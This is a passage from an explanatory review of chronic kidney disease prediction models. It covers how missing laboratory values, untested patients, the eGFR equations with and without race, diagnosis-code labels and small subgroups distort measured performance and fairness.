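The undercount in the hospital codes also lowers the curves, because a correctly flagged person without a code counts as a false alarm. Suppose 100 flagged people include 8 with recorded CKD. At a threshold of 10%, they contribute 8 − 92 / 9 = −2.2, and the model looks harmful. If 15 actually have CKD, the contribution is 15 − 85 / 9 = 5.6. The results also depend on the range of thresholds considered. A threshold below 3% is reasonable for deciding whether to order a cheap blood and urine test, and most of the models helped in that range.

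The results were better for people with type 2 diabetes, among whom CKD was nearly five times as common. Most models were useful for predicting CKD, and three general models (Saranburut, O'Seaghdha and Umesawa) outperformed both default strategies up to thresholds of roughly 25–30%. The gains for kidney failure were modest because only 2.4% of the group developed it, although the Elley and Jardine models outperformed treating nobody at thresholds up to 30%.

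These curves are more relevant to decisions with a higher threshold than testing, such as who should have more frequent check-ups or start a preventive drug earlier. They matter little for deciding whom to test, because the KDIGO guideline already advises testing people with diabetes.

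## Missing laboratory values

A decision threshold helps a doctor only if the model can calculate a patient's risk, and many patients lack some of the laboratory values it needs. In Eniolade's Boston test, seven of the 24 inputs were missing for every patient. More often, a value is missing for only some patients, usually because a doctor chose whom to test. The pattern of missing values then contains information about the patients that a model can learn.

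### Why a result is missing

Doctors mostly order a test when they suspect a problem. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* gives the example of a general practitioner who never measured a patient's cholesterol, probably because earlier visits suggested a low risk of heart disease. That patient is likely to do better than one whose cholesterol the doctor did check. The article also cites a study of common laboratory tests in which the time a test was ordered often predicted death within three years better than the result did.

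Some kidney tests are missing from patient records far more often than others. Most routine blood panels include creatinine, but the ACR needs a separate urine sample, which a clinician must have a reason to request. In the hospital data behind *MLP-CKD*, a 2026 model for detecting advanced kidney disease from admission blood tests, creatinine was missing for 2.7% of patients and blood albumin for 69.2%. In the Salford general-practice records, urine protein was missing for 94.6% of patients, so *An external validation of models* left it out, although two of the seven models being tested used it. Patients are also not selected for urine testing at random. *Analysis of the kidney failure risk equation implementation in routine clinical practice* found that, among adults with CKD in Glasgow, those with diabetes had more than twice the odds of an ACR test.

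### Three mechanisms

Statisticians classify gaps by what determines the chance that a value is absent.

A laboratory value is missing completely at random if the chance that it is missing has nothing to do with the patient. For example, a technician may drop a tube, or the creatinine analyzer may fail for a day. The remaining results are then a fair sample of all results, so a researcher who deletes the incomplete records loses only precision.

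A value is missing at random if the chance that it is missing depends only on recorded information. Suppose doctors request an ACR for most patients with diabetes and few others, but within each group their choice doesn't depend on what the ACR would have been. The missing values are then missing at random, even though testing is far from random in the everyday sense. A researcher can estimate them from tested patients with the same recorded diabetes status.

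A value is missing not at random if the chance that it is missing depends on the value itself or on something not in the record. For example, patients with a lot of protein in their urine may notice foam, mention it, and get an ACR test, and the doctor may not record the foam. Untested patients then have lower ACRs on average than tested patients with identical records, so estimates of their ACRs based on the tested patients will be too high.

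The observed data cannot show which of the last two mechanisms applies, because that depends on the missing values themselves. The mechanism can also change between model development and clinical use. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, point out that when testing depends on the outcome, a researcher who knows the outcomes can treat the gaps as missing at random. For a clinic that does not yet know a new patient's outcome, the same gaps are missing not at random.

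### What the gaps alone reveal in the UCI dataset

Records labeled CKD in the UCI dataset are missing an average of 3.63 of the 24 predictors, compared with 0.69 for the other records. Yang and Zhao counted the missing values for each predictor, and the table shows their counts for eight predictors.

| Missing result | Records labeled CKD | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Red blood cells in urine | 57% | 6% |
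| Red blood cell count | 50% | 5% |
| White blood cell count | 40% | 5% |
| Potassium | 33% | 3% |
| Sodium | 33% | 3% |
| Hemoglobin | 18% | 4% |
| Urine albumin | 16% | 3% |
| Creatinine | 5% | 3% |

They then replaced every value with a 1 if it was missing and a 0 if it was present, and trained two models on only these indicators. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.85 and an accuracy of 81%, and Extra Trees reached 0.88 and 82%. Simply labeling every incomplete record as CKD would be nearly as accurate, correctly classifying 207 of the 250 CKD records and 115 of the 150 others, or 80.5% of all 400.

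Surprisingly, the untested patients here are the ill ones, whereas in the cholesterol example they are the healthier ones. The donors' page does not explain the difference. Perhaps the comparison patients had a full panel as part of a health check, while doctors treating known kidney disease ordered only the tests they needed that day. Whatever the reason, the pattern comes from how one hospital collected its records. A model that learned it would be more likely to give a CKD label to healthy people in an ordinary clinic, because they have few tests on file.

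Deleting incomplete records does not solve the problem. It leaves 158 of the 400 records, 115 non-CKD and 43 CKD, so the share of CKD cases falls from 62.5% to 27%. The accuracy of a model that never flagged anyone would rise from 37.5% to 73%. The remaining CKD cases are also an unusual group, the one in six CKD patients with complete test results, which helps to explain the perfect scores of some pipelines that deleted incomplete records.

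Filling in the missing values does not remove the signal either. Of the 88 records without a potassium value, 83 are CKD records. If a developer fills all 88 with the same median, a tree-based model can isolate a narrow range around it that contains mostly CKD records. Yang and Zhao also tried multiple imputation, a more careful method, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. They acknowledge that their pipelines may still have benefited from the gaps. Nobody has measured how much of the near-perfect score depends on them, and this would be hard to do because several other groups of predictors are each almost enough to produce it.

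### One new patient with a gap

Some methods of handling missing laboratory values work when developing a model but not when using it in a clinic, because they depend on having thousands of records with known outcomes, and a clinic is assessing one patient whose outcome is unknown.

Suppose a model forecasts serious loss of kidney function within five years from age, diabetes, eGFR and ACR. A 62-year-old man has diabetes, an eGFR of 70 and no ACR on file. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

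Median filling replaces the missing ACR with the middle value from the training data, say 12, and the model returns a risk of 4%. The clinic must store the training median for each predictor, because the model was fitted with that value. However, the man gets the same ACR as every other patient whose ACR is missing, although people with diabetes tend to have higher values. Regression filling addresses this by predicting his ACR from his other values, and it needs one stored equation per predictor. The developer must leave the outcome out of that equation, or the filled values in the training data will contain information about the outcome.

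Nearest-neighbor imputation replaces a patient's missing value with the average from the training patients who resemble him most. It first rescales the predictors so that white-cell counts in the thousands don't outweigh creatinine values near 1. If his five closest matches have ACRs of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 80, their average is 30 and his predicted risk becomes 7%. The model must be distributed with all or many of its training records, which privacy rules may forbid. The method is also unreliable for a patient with many missing values, because there are few values left to match on.

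Multiple imputation admits that the missing value is uncertain. During development it works like this:

1. The developer fits a model that predicts ACR from the other predictors and the outcome.
2. For every gap, the software draws a plausible value at random from that model's range of predictions. Repeating this several times produces several complete datasets.
3. The developer fits the risk model on each dataset and averages the results.

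Step 1 has to include the outcome. Without it, the drawn ACRs would be too weakly related to later kidney disease, and the final model would give ACR too little weight. But a clinic can't know the man's future outcome, so it needs a version of the filling model that doesn't use it. If that version draws ACRs of 8, 15, 25, 60 and 180, with risks of 3%, 5%, 6%, 10% and 21%, his average risk is 9%. This is more than double the 4% from median filling, because the few high values he might have account for much of his risk. With a referral threshold of 5%, the choice of method would decide whether he saw a specialist. A variant called stacked imputation adds the new patient to a large existing dataset and reruns the whole procedure, which requires the dataset and enough computing power at the point of care.

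A missing-value indicator is an extra column that holds a 1 when the test is absent and a 0 when it is present. The model gives this column its own weight, in addition to using whatever value fills the gap. To fill in this column for a new patient, the clinic only needs to know whether the test is absent. It is harder for the clinic to check whether a missing test still means what it did in the training data.

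Some tree methods, including XGBoost, accept missing values directly. At each split, training chooses the branch that better fits patients without the value, and new patients without it follow the same branch. This works only if some values of that predictor were missing in the training data. If every training patient had a urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio, the model cannot learn which branch suits a patient without one, and the software falls back on a built-in rule.

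A developer can also fit a separate model for each set of available tests, each one trained on the patients who had exactly that set. The man would get the model for people with an age, a diabetes status and an eGFR but no ACR. But the number of sets doubles with each predictor that may be missing, so 24 such predictors give nearly 17 million sets, most of which contain no patients. *Developing a new albuminuria-free risk prediction equation for kidney failure* presents a small-scale version of this approach, an alternative to the KFRE for people without an ACR. In *Predicting kidney failure risk without albuminuria*, Walker and Lees (2026) welcome the equation because too few patients get the urine test, but add that the test matters for more than predicting kidney failure.

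Finally, the software can withhold its prediction and prompt for the missing test. Jin, Jing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting 12- and 24-month documented CKD progression from routine laboratory data* for laboratory alerts, such as anemia and high potassium, in CKD patients at a Shanghai hospital. Each alert could be positive, negative or not evaluable, and a missing result never counted as negative. For CKD screening this is often the best option, since the missing test is usually cheap, but someone has to order it and the patient has to turn up for it.

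### Matching development to use

The methods also differ in which risk they estimate. In *Prediction with Missing Data*, Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) distinguish the risk given only the available values from the risk given those values and the fact that the rest are missing. Their example is a patient with a head injury who may be taking blood thinners. If the patient cannot say whether they are, that in itself indicates a higher risk of brain injury.

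The risk that takes the gaps into account is at least as accurate as the risk that ignores them, as long as the reasons for the gaps stay the same. Indicators, trees that accept gaps and separate models can all estimate it under any of the three mechanisms, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Median filling followed by a flexible model can too, as in the potassium effect described above. Estimating the risk that ignores the gaps is harder and usually requires values that are missing at random, but a change in testing practice does not affect that risk.

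Catoire and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and then tried it on 678 people whom ambulances had brought to a Bordeaux trauma center after high-speed accidents. The blood-oxygen predictor was missing for 33% of the severely injured and 14% of the others. The Brier score was 0.165 for separate models, 0.228 for multiple imputation, and 0.299 for multiple imputation with indicators. Since 21.7% of the patients were severely injured, giving everyone that risk would have scored 0.170. The separate models barely beat that baseline, and the other two did worse. Multiple imputation also did much worse than separate models among the 424 patients with no missing values (0.229 against 0.129). Some other fault in the fit therefore seems a likelier explanation for the results than the handling of the gaps, though the gaps may have carried information, as Catoire and colleagues concluded.

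Tsvetanova and colleagues provide better evidence on the practical question. They simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 people for development, another 100,000 for validation, and two predictors. They removed 10%, 20% or 50% of one predictor's values under several missingness mechanisms. They then developed models with each method for handling missing values, validated every model with each method, and compared the results with the models' performance in use.

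If the clinic will require complete tests, developing and validating the model worked best with either complete data or multiple imputation that includes the outcome. If the clinic will accept missing values, development, validation and clinical use all need the same method for handling them. Using different methods mainly harmed calibration. The method used to fill gaps in the validation data affected the accuracy of the performance estimate more than the method used in development, so a hospital testing another group's model should handle gaps as it will in daily use. When the chance that a value was missing depended on both the value itself and the outcome, no method correctly estimated performance in patients with complete tests.

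Part of this result is true by definition, because the study counted the method used in the clinic as the correct answer. The study also covered only regression models and very large samples. The same comparison on 6,600 lung-surgery patients, of whom 204 died within 90 days, gave a less clear result. Validating with regression filling gave nearly the same answer as validating with multiple imputation, while separate models, mean filling and deletion gave quite different ones. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022), an earlier simulation, gave compatible advice but warned that indicators can make the model worse if testing depended on the outcome and the clinic will require complete tests.

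Missing values are often handled differently in development and in clinical use. The QRISK formula for cardiovascular risk was developed using multiple imputation that included the outcome, but when a doctor lacks a value, the calculator fills in an average. *Prediction of estimated glomerular filtration rate slope and kidney prognosis* filled each gap with the nearest result from the month before or after the visit and used indicators for values that were still missing. A clinic has no later results at the time of the visit, so its data will have more gaps than the training data, and different ones.

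### How a screening program changes the gaps

A model that has learned from which laboratory values are missing depends on doctors continuing to test the same people for the same reasons, but screening is meant to change whom they test and why.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 at-risk patients will lose kidney function. Before the screening program, doctors order an ACR only for the 300 patients who worry them. Of those, 75 go on to lose kidney function, as do 25 of the 700 untested patients. A model with an indicator for missing ACRs learns that the risk is 25% for tested patients and under 4% for untested ones. Once the clinic tests everyone, the model treats all 1,000 patients as if a worried doctor had ordered the test. With no other information, it would give each of them a 25% risk, although the average is 10%. The ACR results would correct part of this error, but the model would still count having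 been tested as a sign of higher risk.

The reason an ACR is missing can also change. If the clinic invites all 1,000 people and 800 attend, the 200 without an ACR are those who did not come, some because they were too ill, rather than those whom doctors considered healthy. The model still gives them a risk under 4%.

Catoire and colleagues call this missingness shift. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term clinical presence shift for much the same thing and notes that it can happen even when the patients and the disease have not changed. Validating a model on old records from the same hospital will not reveal the shift, because those records reflect the old testing habits. Tsvetanova and colleagues included scenarios in which the missingness mechanism changed between development and validation. Refitting the imputation equations on the new data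 reduced the error somewhat but did not remove it.

Laboratory testing habits also change without a program. In Jin and colleagues' hospital, urea was missing for 7.0% of patients in the development period and 14.3% in the later one. A developer can at least measure how much a model depends on these habits by repeating Yang and Zhao's test, which trains a model only on which values are missing. An AUROC close to 0.5 would be reassuring, but 0.88 is a reason to leave out the missingness indicators and estimate the missing values instead, even if the model becomes somewhat less accurate on the old records.

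### People counted as healthy because nobody tested them

Labels for CKD are also often missing, because many people never complete the tests needed for a diagnosis. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, write that clinical machine-learning developers usually label everyone without a positive test as negative. Developers justify this by arguing that a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to such patients.

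It is often wrong to assume that a patient with no recorded CKD diagnosis, or with missing test results, is healthy. *Prevalence, outcomes, and cost of chronic kidney disease in a contemporary population* reports that, among 2.4 million patients in 11 countries, only 34% of those whose laboratory results met the KDIGO criteria had a recorded diagnosis. Labels based on diagnosis codes would count the other two-thirds as healthy. Labels based on laboratory results can also miss cases, because few people with a normal eGFR get a urine test. *Estimating the cost of chronic kidney disease in Australia* reports that a survey of a random sample of the Australian population found a raised ACR in 9.7% of people with an eGFR of 60 to 89. Someone with an eGFR of 75 and no ACR may therefore have CKD. Someone with one eGFR of 52 and no second test may also have it, but a strict two-test rule would count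 them as healthy.

Missing laboratory values can greatly inflate a classifier's measured sensitivity. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have CKD, and a classifier flags 60 of them and 90 of the other 900. Doctors complete the tests for 80% of the flagged people and 10% of the rest, either because they saw the flag or because they consider the same factors as the model, such as age and diabetes. They confirm CKD in 48 flagged people and 4 unflagged ones. If the evaluation includes only people with complete tests, the measured sensitivity is 48/52, or 92%, although the true sensitivity is 60%.

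| | Everyone tested | Untested counted as healthy | Untested left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that the model flagged | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Cases that it missed | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 92% | 92% |
| Specificity | 90% | 89% | 53% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 32% | 40% |

The model misses 40 cases, but 36 of them are not counted as misses because nobody tested those people. Excluding untested people from the analysis gives the same inflated sensitivity and also badly distorts the specificity. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls this pattern partial verification bias. Sensitivity is inflated because flagged people were more likely to be tested. If doctors had tested the same share of flagged and unflagged people, sensitivity would have been about 60% in both columns.

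A researcher who knows the testing rates can correct the figures by scaling up. Dividing 48 by 0.8 gives 60 cases, and dividing 4 by 0.1 gives 40, for a corrected sensitivity of 60%. This is valid only if doctors chose whom to test at random within each group, and the result depends heavily on the 4. If chance had produced 2 cases instead, the corrected sensitivity would be 75%, and with 7 it would be 46%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* finds the same problem in simulations of studies with few false negatives. In its example, scaling up reduces a cancer scan's apparent sensitivity from 91% to 57%.

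Forecasting models also have missing values at the end of the forecast period, when patients do not come back for testing. Jin and colleagues counted a patient as free of progression only if a kidney test at or after the end of that period showed it. At 24 months they could not evaluate 65.3% of the 251 patients in their later group. Some patients had several forecasts. Of the 247 forecasts that the researchers could check, 50 (20%) ended in progression. Had they counted the other 316 as free of progression, the rate would have been 9%. The 20% is probably too high, since people who keep coming for tests tend to be sicker. But the hospital had no dates of death, so some of the patients who did not return may have had worse outcomes than anyone in the data.

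False negatives in the labels also affect later care, as Chang and colleagues describe. The model learns that people doctors rarely test are at low risk, doctors who trust the model continue not to test them, and the next round of training data confirms the prediction. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes correcting for this with expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating how likely each untested person is to have the disease and refitting the model with those estimates as labels. Like scaling up, this method depends on assumptions about how doctors choose whom to test.

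Testing a random sample of the people the model did not flag avoids those assumptions but takes many tests. In the example above, 200 random tests among the 850 unflagged people would find about nine of the missed cases, and finding 25 would take about 530 tests.

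## Performance in different groups of patients

A classifier's overall score can hide a failure in one group of patients, even after correction for people who were never tested. Suppose 1,000 people have CKD, 900 of them in one group and 100 in another. A classifier that finds 765 of the 900 and 45 of the 100 has an overall sensitivity of 81%, but it misses more than half the cases in the smaller group.

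A model's AUROC across all patients can be well above 0.5 even if the model can't distinguish people with CKD from people without it within any age group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 older people and 20 of 1,000 younger people have CKD. A model that gives every older person the same risk and every younger person a lower one has an AUROC of 0.5 in each group, the same as guessing. Its AUROC for all 2,000 people is 0.73, because it correctly ranks every older person with CKD above every younger person without it.

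A model can fail in one group because the training data contain too few cases from it, or because the disease is more or less common there, which makes the predicted risks too low or too high. The same input can also mean different things in different groups. A creatinine of 1.3 milligrams per deciliter gives a 50-year-old man an eGFR of 67 and a woman of the same age an eGFR of 50. The UCI dataset does not record sex, so a model trained on it has to treat the two alike. Finally, the label may be wrong more often in one group. The model then learns the error, and testing against the same label will not reveal it.

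Differences between patient groups appeared early in models of acute kidney injury. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind published a model that predicted the condition up to 48 hours ahead, trained on US veterans, 94% of whom were men. Cao and colleagues rebuilt it in 2022 and found that it performed worse in women than in men, both among veterans and at a university hospital. Updating the model with the hospital's data, which had a more even balance of men and women, largely closed the gap at the hospital, but it persisted among veterans.

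### A label that depends on muscle

Most CKD labels are based at least partly on eGFR, which is itself a prediction. Age and sex are only rough stand-ins in the formulas for muscle mass and other influences on creatinine, according to Tufts Medicine's *Estimating equations*, a page from the group that developed the standard formulas. The formulas cannot account for an individual's muscle wasting, so eGFR is least reliable in people with severe illness.

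An 80-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.2 has an eGFR of 46. If she loses muscle and her creatinine falls to 0.9, her eGFR rises to 65 even though her kidney function hasn't changed. If her urine is normal and she has no other marker of kidney damage, a developer would label her as having CKD before the muscle loss and as healthy after it. A model trained on many such records could learn that signs of frailty, such as weight loss, make CKD less likely.

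### One patient, two equations

The older equations also included race. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces this to a 1999 formula, whose developers justified it by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average. The 2009 equation from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group, multiplied the eGFR of Black patients by 1.159. Race is a social category and a poor guide to any one person's muscle. In 2021 the same group published a version without it, described by Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. For men with a creatinine above 0.9, the two equations are:

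2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Take a 55-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 1.40:

1. Under the 2009 equation, the creatinine term is 0.586 and the age term is 0.676. Multiplying both by 141 gives 56.
2. Multiplying by 1.159 for race raises the result to 65, which is above the cutoff of 60.
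3. Under the 2021 equation, the terms are 0.588 and 0.710. Multiplying both by 142 gives 59, which is below the cutoff.

| 55-year-old man | Creatinine | 2009 eGFR | 2021 eGFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.40 | 65 | 59 |
| Not Black | 1.40 | 56 | 59 |
| Not Black | 1.35 | 58 | 62 |

If these men had normal urine and the same results three months later, the first would change from healthy to CKD and the third from CKD to healthy. A hospital that switched equations and stored only the calculated eGFR would therefore have two definitions of CKD in one database. A developer can avoid this by recalculating every eGFR from the original creatinine with one equation.

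General-purpose AI models can also repeat the old formula. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models often gave race-based equations when asked how to estimate kidney function.

### Removing race moved the error

Inker and colleagues compared the equations with measured filtration, which a laboratory determines by tracking how fast the body clears an injected substance. Their validation data covered 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error; a positive number means the equation overestimated kidney function.

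| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, leaving out the race multiplier | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, creatinine only | −3.6 | +3.9 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 |

The 2009 equation overestimated kidney function in Black participants, which could delay their diagnosis. Some hospitals responded by dropping the race multiplier, which led them to underestimate Black patients' kidney function by a larger amount. The 2021 creatinine equation splits the error between Black and non-Black participants, but the gap between the two groups' errors is 7.6 points, the same as when hospitals dropped the multiplier. When Inker and colleagues changed the share of Black participants in the development data, the size of each group's error changed but the gap stayed the same.

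Adding cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does, reduces the gap to 3.0 points, but inflammation, obesity, smoking and thyroid disease can distort its level. In *eGFR Equations for Adults*, the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases prefers using both markers but notes that clinics do not routinely measure cystatin C. Most patients' labels will therefore still be based on creatinine alone.

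### What happened to diagnosis rates

Inker and colleagues projected that the 2021 creatinine equation would raise the prevalence of CKD among Black American adults from 14.3% to 16.3% and lower it among other adults from 11.7% to 10.3%. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* (Oliver, Nee and colleagues, 2024) applied the old and new equations to 1.5 million adults in the US Military Health System and found a much larger relative change. The study counted only people whose eGFR stayed below 60 for at least 90 days.

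| | 2009 equation | 2021 equation | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black adults | 4,147 (1.47%) | 6,556 (2.32%) | +58% |
| Other adults | 27,596 (2.26%) | 19,213 (1.58%) | −30% |
| All adults | 31,743 (2.11%) | 25,769 (1.71%) | −19% |

Reduced kidney function was less common in Black adults than in others under the old equation and more common under the new one. A developer who looked only at the last row would see a modest fall. Two other American estimates put the increase among Black adults at 23% and 11%. Oliver and colleagues attribute part of the difference to method, since neither estimate required a repeat test and the 11% estimate also counted people with a raised ACR, whose diagnosis does not depend on the equation.

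The effect varies between countries. Among 67,233 adults in eight Asian cohorts, the new equation reduced the share with an eGFR below 60 from 8.6% to 6.4%, according to *Impact of Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) GFR Estimating Equations*. In 21,617 adults from six ethnic groups in Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found almost no change in who counted as having CKD. Those participants were aged 18 to 70, and the definition of CKD included urine results.

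European kidney specialists have advised against adopting the American equation, partly because the populations differ. *Kidney function and kidney failure prediction in a large multiethnic population* (Diao, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) compared the American equation with a European alternative in 1.9 million Israeli adults. Age-adjusted CKD prevalence was 8.5% with the American equation and 10.8% with the European one. Yet the AUROC for kidney failure within five years differed by at most 0.016 among the four equations tested. The choice of equation therefore has little effect on how well patients are ranked by risk of kidney failure, but it changes whether about one adult in 40 is classified as having CKD.

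Part of the 2.3-point difference may come from the typical creatinine values used in the European equation, which compares each person's creatinine with a typical value for the population. Diao and colleagues used default values that were below the medians in their own data, which lowers the eGFR. They did this to avoid adjusting one equation to local patients and not the others.

### Did the new label change care?

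Reclassifying people does not by itself change how doctors treat them. Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, studied 547,194 patients at Stanford Health Care before and after it adopted the 2021 equation. Black patients' eGFR fell by 10% on average, and 18% of their measurements moved to a more severe stage. After the change, doctors referred an estimated 34 of every 10,000 Black patients to kidney specialists each quarter, compared with an estimated 38 if the old equation had stayed in place.

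Most of the stage changes were between the two mildest stages, at which doctors seldom refer patients. Only 5% of the patients were Black, and the 95% interval for the effect on their referrals runs from a 43% fall to a 23% rise, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

The equation had a larger effect where a rule depended on it. American patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20, and the old equation delayed this for Black patients. A national policy later required transplant centers to restore the lost time. *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (epocrates, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years, and that the policy was associated with 5.3 extra transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates.

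Critics of the new equation object that its lower eGFR values for Black patients could lead doctors to overdiagnose CKD and withhold drugs that are unsafe at low kidney function, while its higher values for other patients could hide disease. Inker and colleagues acknowledge both risks.

The race-free creatinine equation also affects risk prediction. It moves Black patients with healthier kidneys into lower eGFR bands, which makes the average risk in those bands look smaller. AJMC's *Dual biomarker approach best for equitable kidney disease risk assessment* describes a study in which the difference in five-year risk between Black and other patients shrank from 1.4 percentage points to 0.37 under this equation. But over 13 years, 8% of the Black participants and 4% of the others needed dialysis or a transplant. Doctors who relied on that eGFR could refer Black patients too late.

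A Black/non-Black split overlooks differences among non-Black people, including those of Indian descent. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* cites early data in which the 2009 equation substantially overestimated filtration in Indians. If those data are right, the 2021 equation would miss even more cases of kidney disease in Indians, because it gives non-Black people higher values than the 2009 equation does. The UCI dataset probably came from this population.

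### Diagnosis codes as labels

Developers who use recorded diagnoses as labels avoid choosing an equation, but their models may learn whom doctors diagnose rather than who is ill. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured this difference in 186,449 UK Biobank participants, all of whom gave blood at enrollment whether or not a doctor saw a reason to test them.

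Of the 1,967 people whose eGFR was below 60 by both creatinine and cystatin C, 628 (32%) had no record of kidney disease. Only 55% of the 628 received a recorded diagnosis within five years. After a family doctor's test showed a low eGFR, 37% had a recorded diagnosis a year later, compared with 81% for diabetes.

The team then trained models on different labels and estimated what testing the 10% of undiagnosed people with the highest scores would find. For kidney function, diabetes and anemia, boosted-tree models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with abnormal results than those trained on the enrollment blood tests. This comparison favors the models trained on blood tests, because the same tests determined who counted as abnormal. The enrollment tests were also single measurements. Among 61 people with low kidney function at enrollment who were still undiagnosed when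 the study measured them again years later, 70% still had a low eGFR.

Unequal recording sometimes favors groups that one might expect it to disadvantage. Doctors were more likely to record anemia in non-white patients and in people from the most deprived areas, and the severity of the anemia did not explain this. For low kidney function, the only clear difference was that people tested in the year before enrollment were more likely to get a diagnosis later.

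Biased labels can make a model look fair when it misses more cases in one group than in another. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people with CKD, and doctors have recorded 80 of the cases in one group and 40 in the other. A model finds 90% of the recorded cases and 30% of the unrecorded ones. Measured against the records, its sensitivity is 90% in both groups, but it actually finds 78 of the 100 cases in the first group and 54 in the second.

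### Kidney models tested group by group

Some recent kidney models come with results for separate patient groups, but these are not always informative. *Development and internal validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study of dialysis risk, reports an AUROC of 1.000 for every sex, age and diabetes group. The leading predictors were creatinine, urine albumin and eGFR, so the explanations for the UCI scores also apply here. The study also describes the low risks the model predicted for 22 patients with stage 2 disease as a success, but none of them went on to dialysis, so sensitivity and AUROC cannot be calculated for this group. The developers sensibly limited the model to stages 3 and 4.

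*Eigen-guided transformer* (2026) tested a model that forecasts the course of CKD on 697 American hospital patients. The model's average squared error was 0.0109 in men and 0.0108 in women, and 0.0112 in white patients and 0.0108 in Black patients. The error was lowest in Asian patients, at 0.0087, but there were only 10 of them. Squared error also doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, so a model could overestimate risk in one group, underestimate it in another and have the same error in both.

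*Representation of multimorbidity and frailty* (Walker, Day and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 97 studies of 121 models that predict kidney failure, and 36 of those studies tested the four-variable KFRE. In one study, the KFRE ranked people over 75 by risk about as well as those aged 40 to 75, but it did less well in people with type 2 diabetes than in people without. It also did less well in a study of people with diabetic kidney disease. In another study, it overestimated risk for every cause of kidney disease except polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition, for which it underestimated risk. Adding ethnicity to the equation, and letting it change the weight of eGFR and ACR, substantially improved predictions for South Asian patients.

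Only one of the 97 studies reported how frail its patients were, and it used self-rated health as a substitute. Two reported an overall measure of multimorbidity (two or more long-term conditions). No model used frailty as a predictor, and no study tested a model separately in people with multimorbidity. The only study of people in their eighties with advanced CKD tested four models, and all four performed poorly.

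Models that predict kidney failure need to account for death from other causes, because frail people often die before their kidneys fail. Walker and colleagues found that 68 of the 97 studies did not do this properly. Suppose a group's five-year risk of kidney failure would be 20% if nobody died of anything else, but half would die of other causes in that time. If the two risks are independent and constant, only about 15% will develop kidney failure. A model that treats people who died as if they had merely left the study would predict 20%, and some frail patients would prepare for dialysis that they will never need. Models can also underestimate risk, as one large analysis found for the KFRE in people aged 65 and over.

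### Too few cases to tell

Many subgroup results are too imprecise to show whether there is a problem. If a model detects 20 of the 25 CKD cases in a group, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% interval is about 61% to 91%. The model might miss anywhere from one case in 11 to nearly two in five.

Narrowing that interval to about five points on either side takes roughly 250 cases. At a prevalence of 10%, researchers would have to test about 2,500 people from the group. If the group makes up 5% of the population, as Black patients did at Stanford, a random sample would need about 50,000 people. Recruiting extra people from that group is much cheaper.

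Comparing two groups takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 80% and one of 70%, a study needs about 290 cases in each group. Smaller studies will often miss a real gap and report "no significant difference", which readers may take to mean that the model works equally well in both groups. False alarms are also common. A researcher who checks 20 groups at the usual 5% level should expect about one, even if the model works equally well in all of them.

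Training a separate model for each group makes the shortage of cases worse, because each model learns from fewer of them. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* (Behmard, Koshechkin and colleagues, 2025) compared race-specific models with a pooled one, using about 30,000 patients with CKD. Race-specific models also bring back race just after the eGFR equations dropped it.

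### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Even with a correct label and plenty of cases, a model usually cannot meet every reasonable definition of fairness. One definition requires calibration within each group, so that a predicted risk of 20% means the same thing for everyone. Another requires equal error rates, so that the model misses the same share of cases and wrongly flags the same share of people without the disease in each group. These two goals generally conflict when the disease is more common in one group than in another.

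Let *p* be the prevalence in a group, *x* the average predicted risk of its members with the disease, and *y* the average predicted risk of those without it. If the model is calibrated, the predicted risks add up to the number of cases:

*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*, so *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here, *x* is the average predicted risk for people with chronic kidney disease, and *y* is the average for people without it. If the average predicted risk in each group equals the prevalence, *y* is 0.25 × (1 − *x*) at a prevalence of 20% and about 0.05 × (1 − *x*) at 5%. Both *x* and *y* can be the same in the two groups only if prediction is perfect, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Otherwise, if people with the disease get the same average risk in both groups, people without it must get a higher average risk in the group where the disease is more common.

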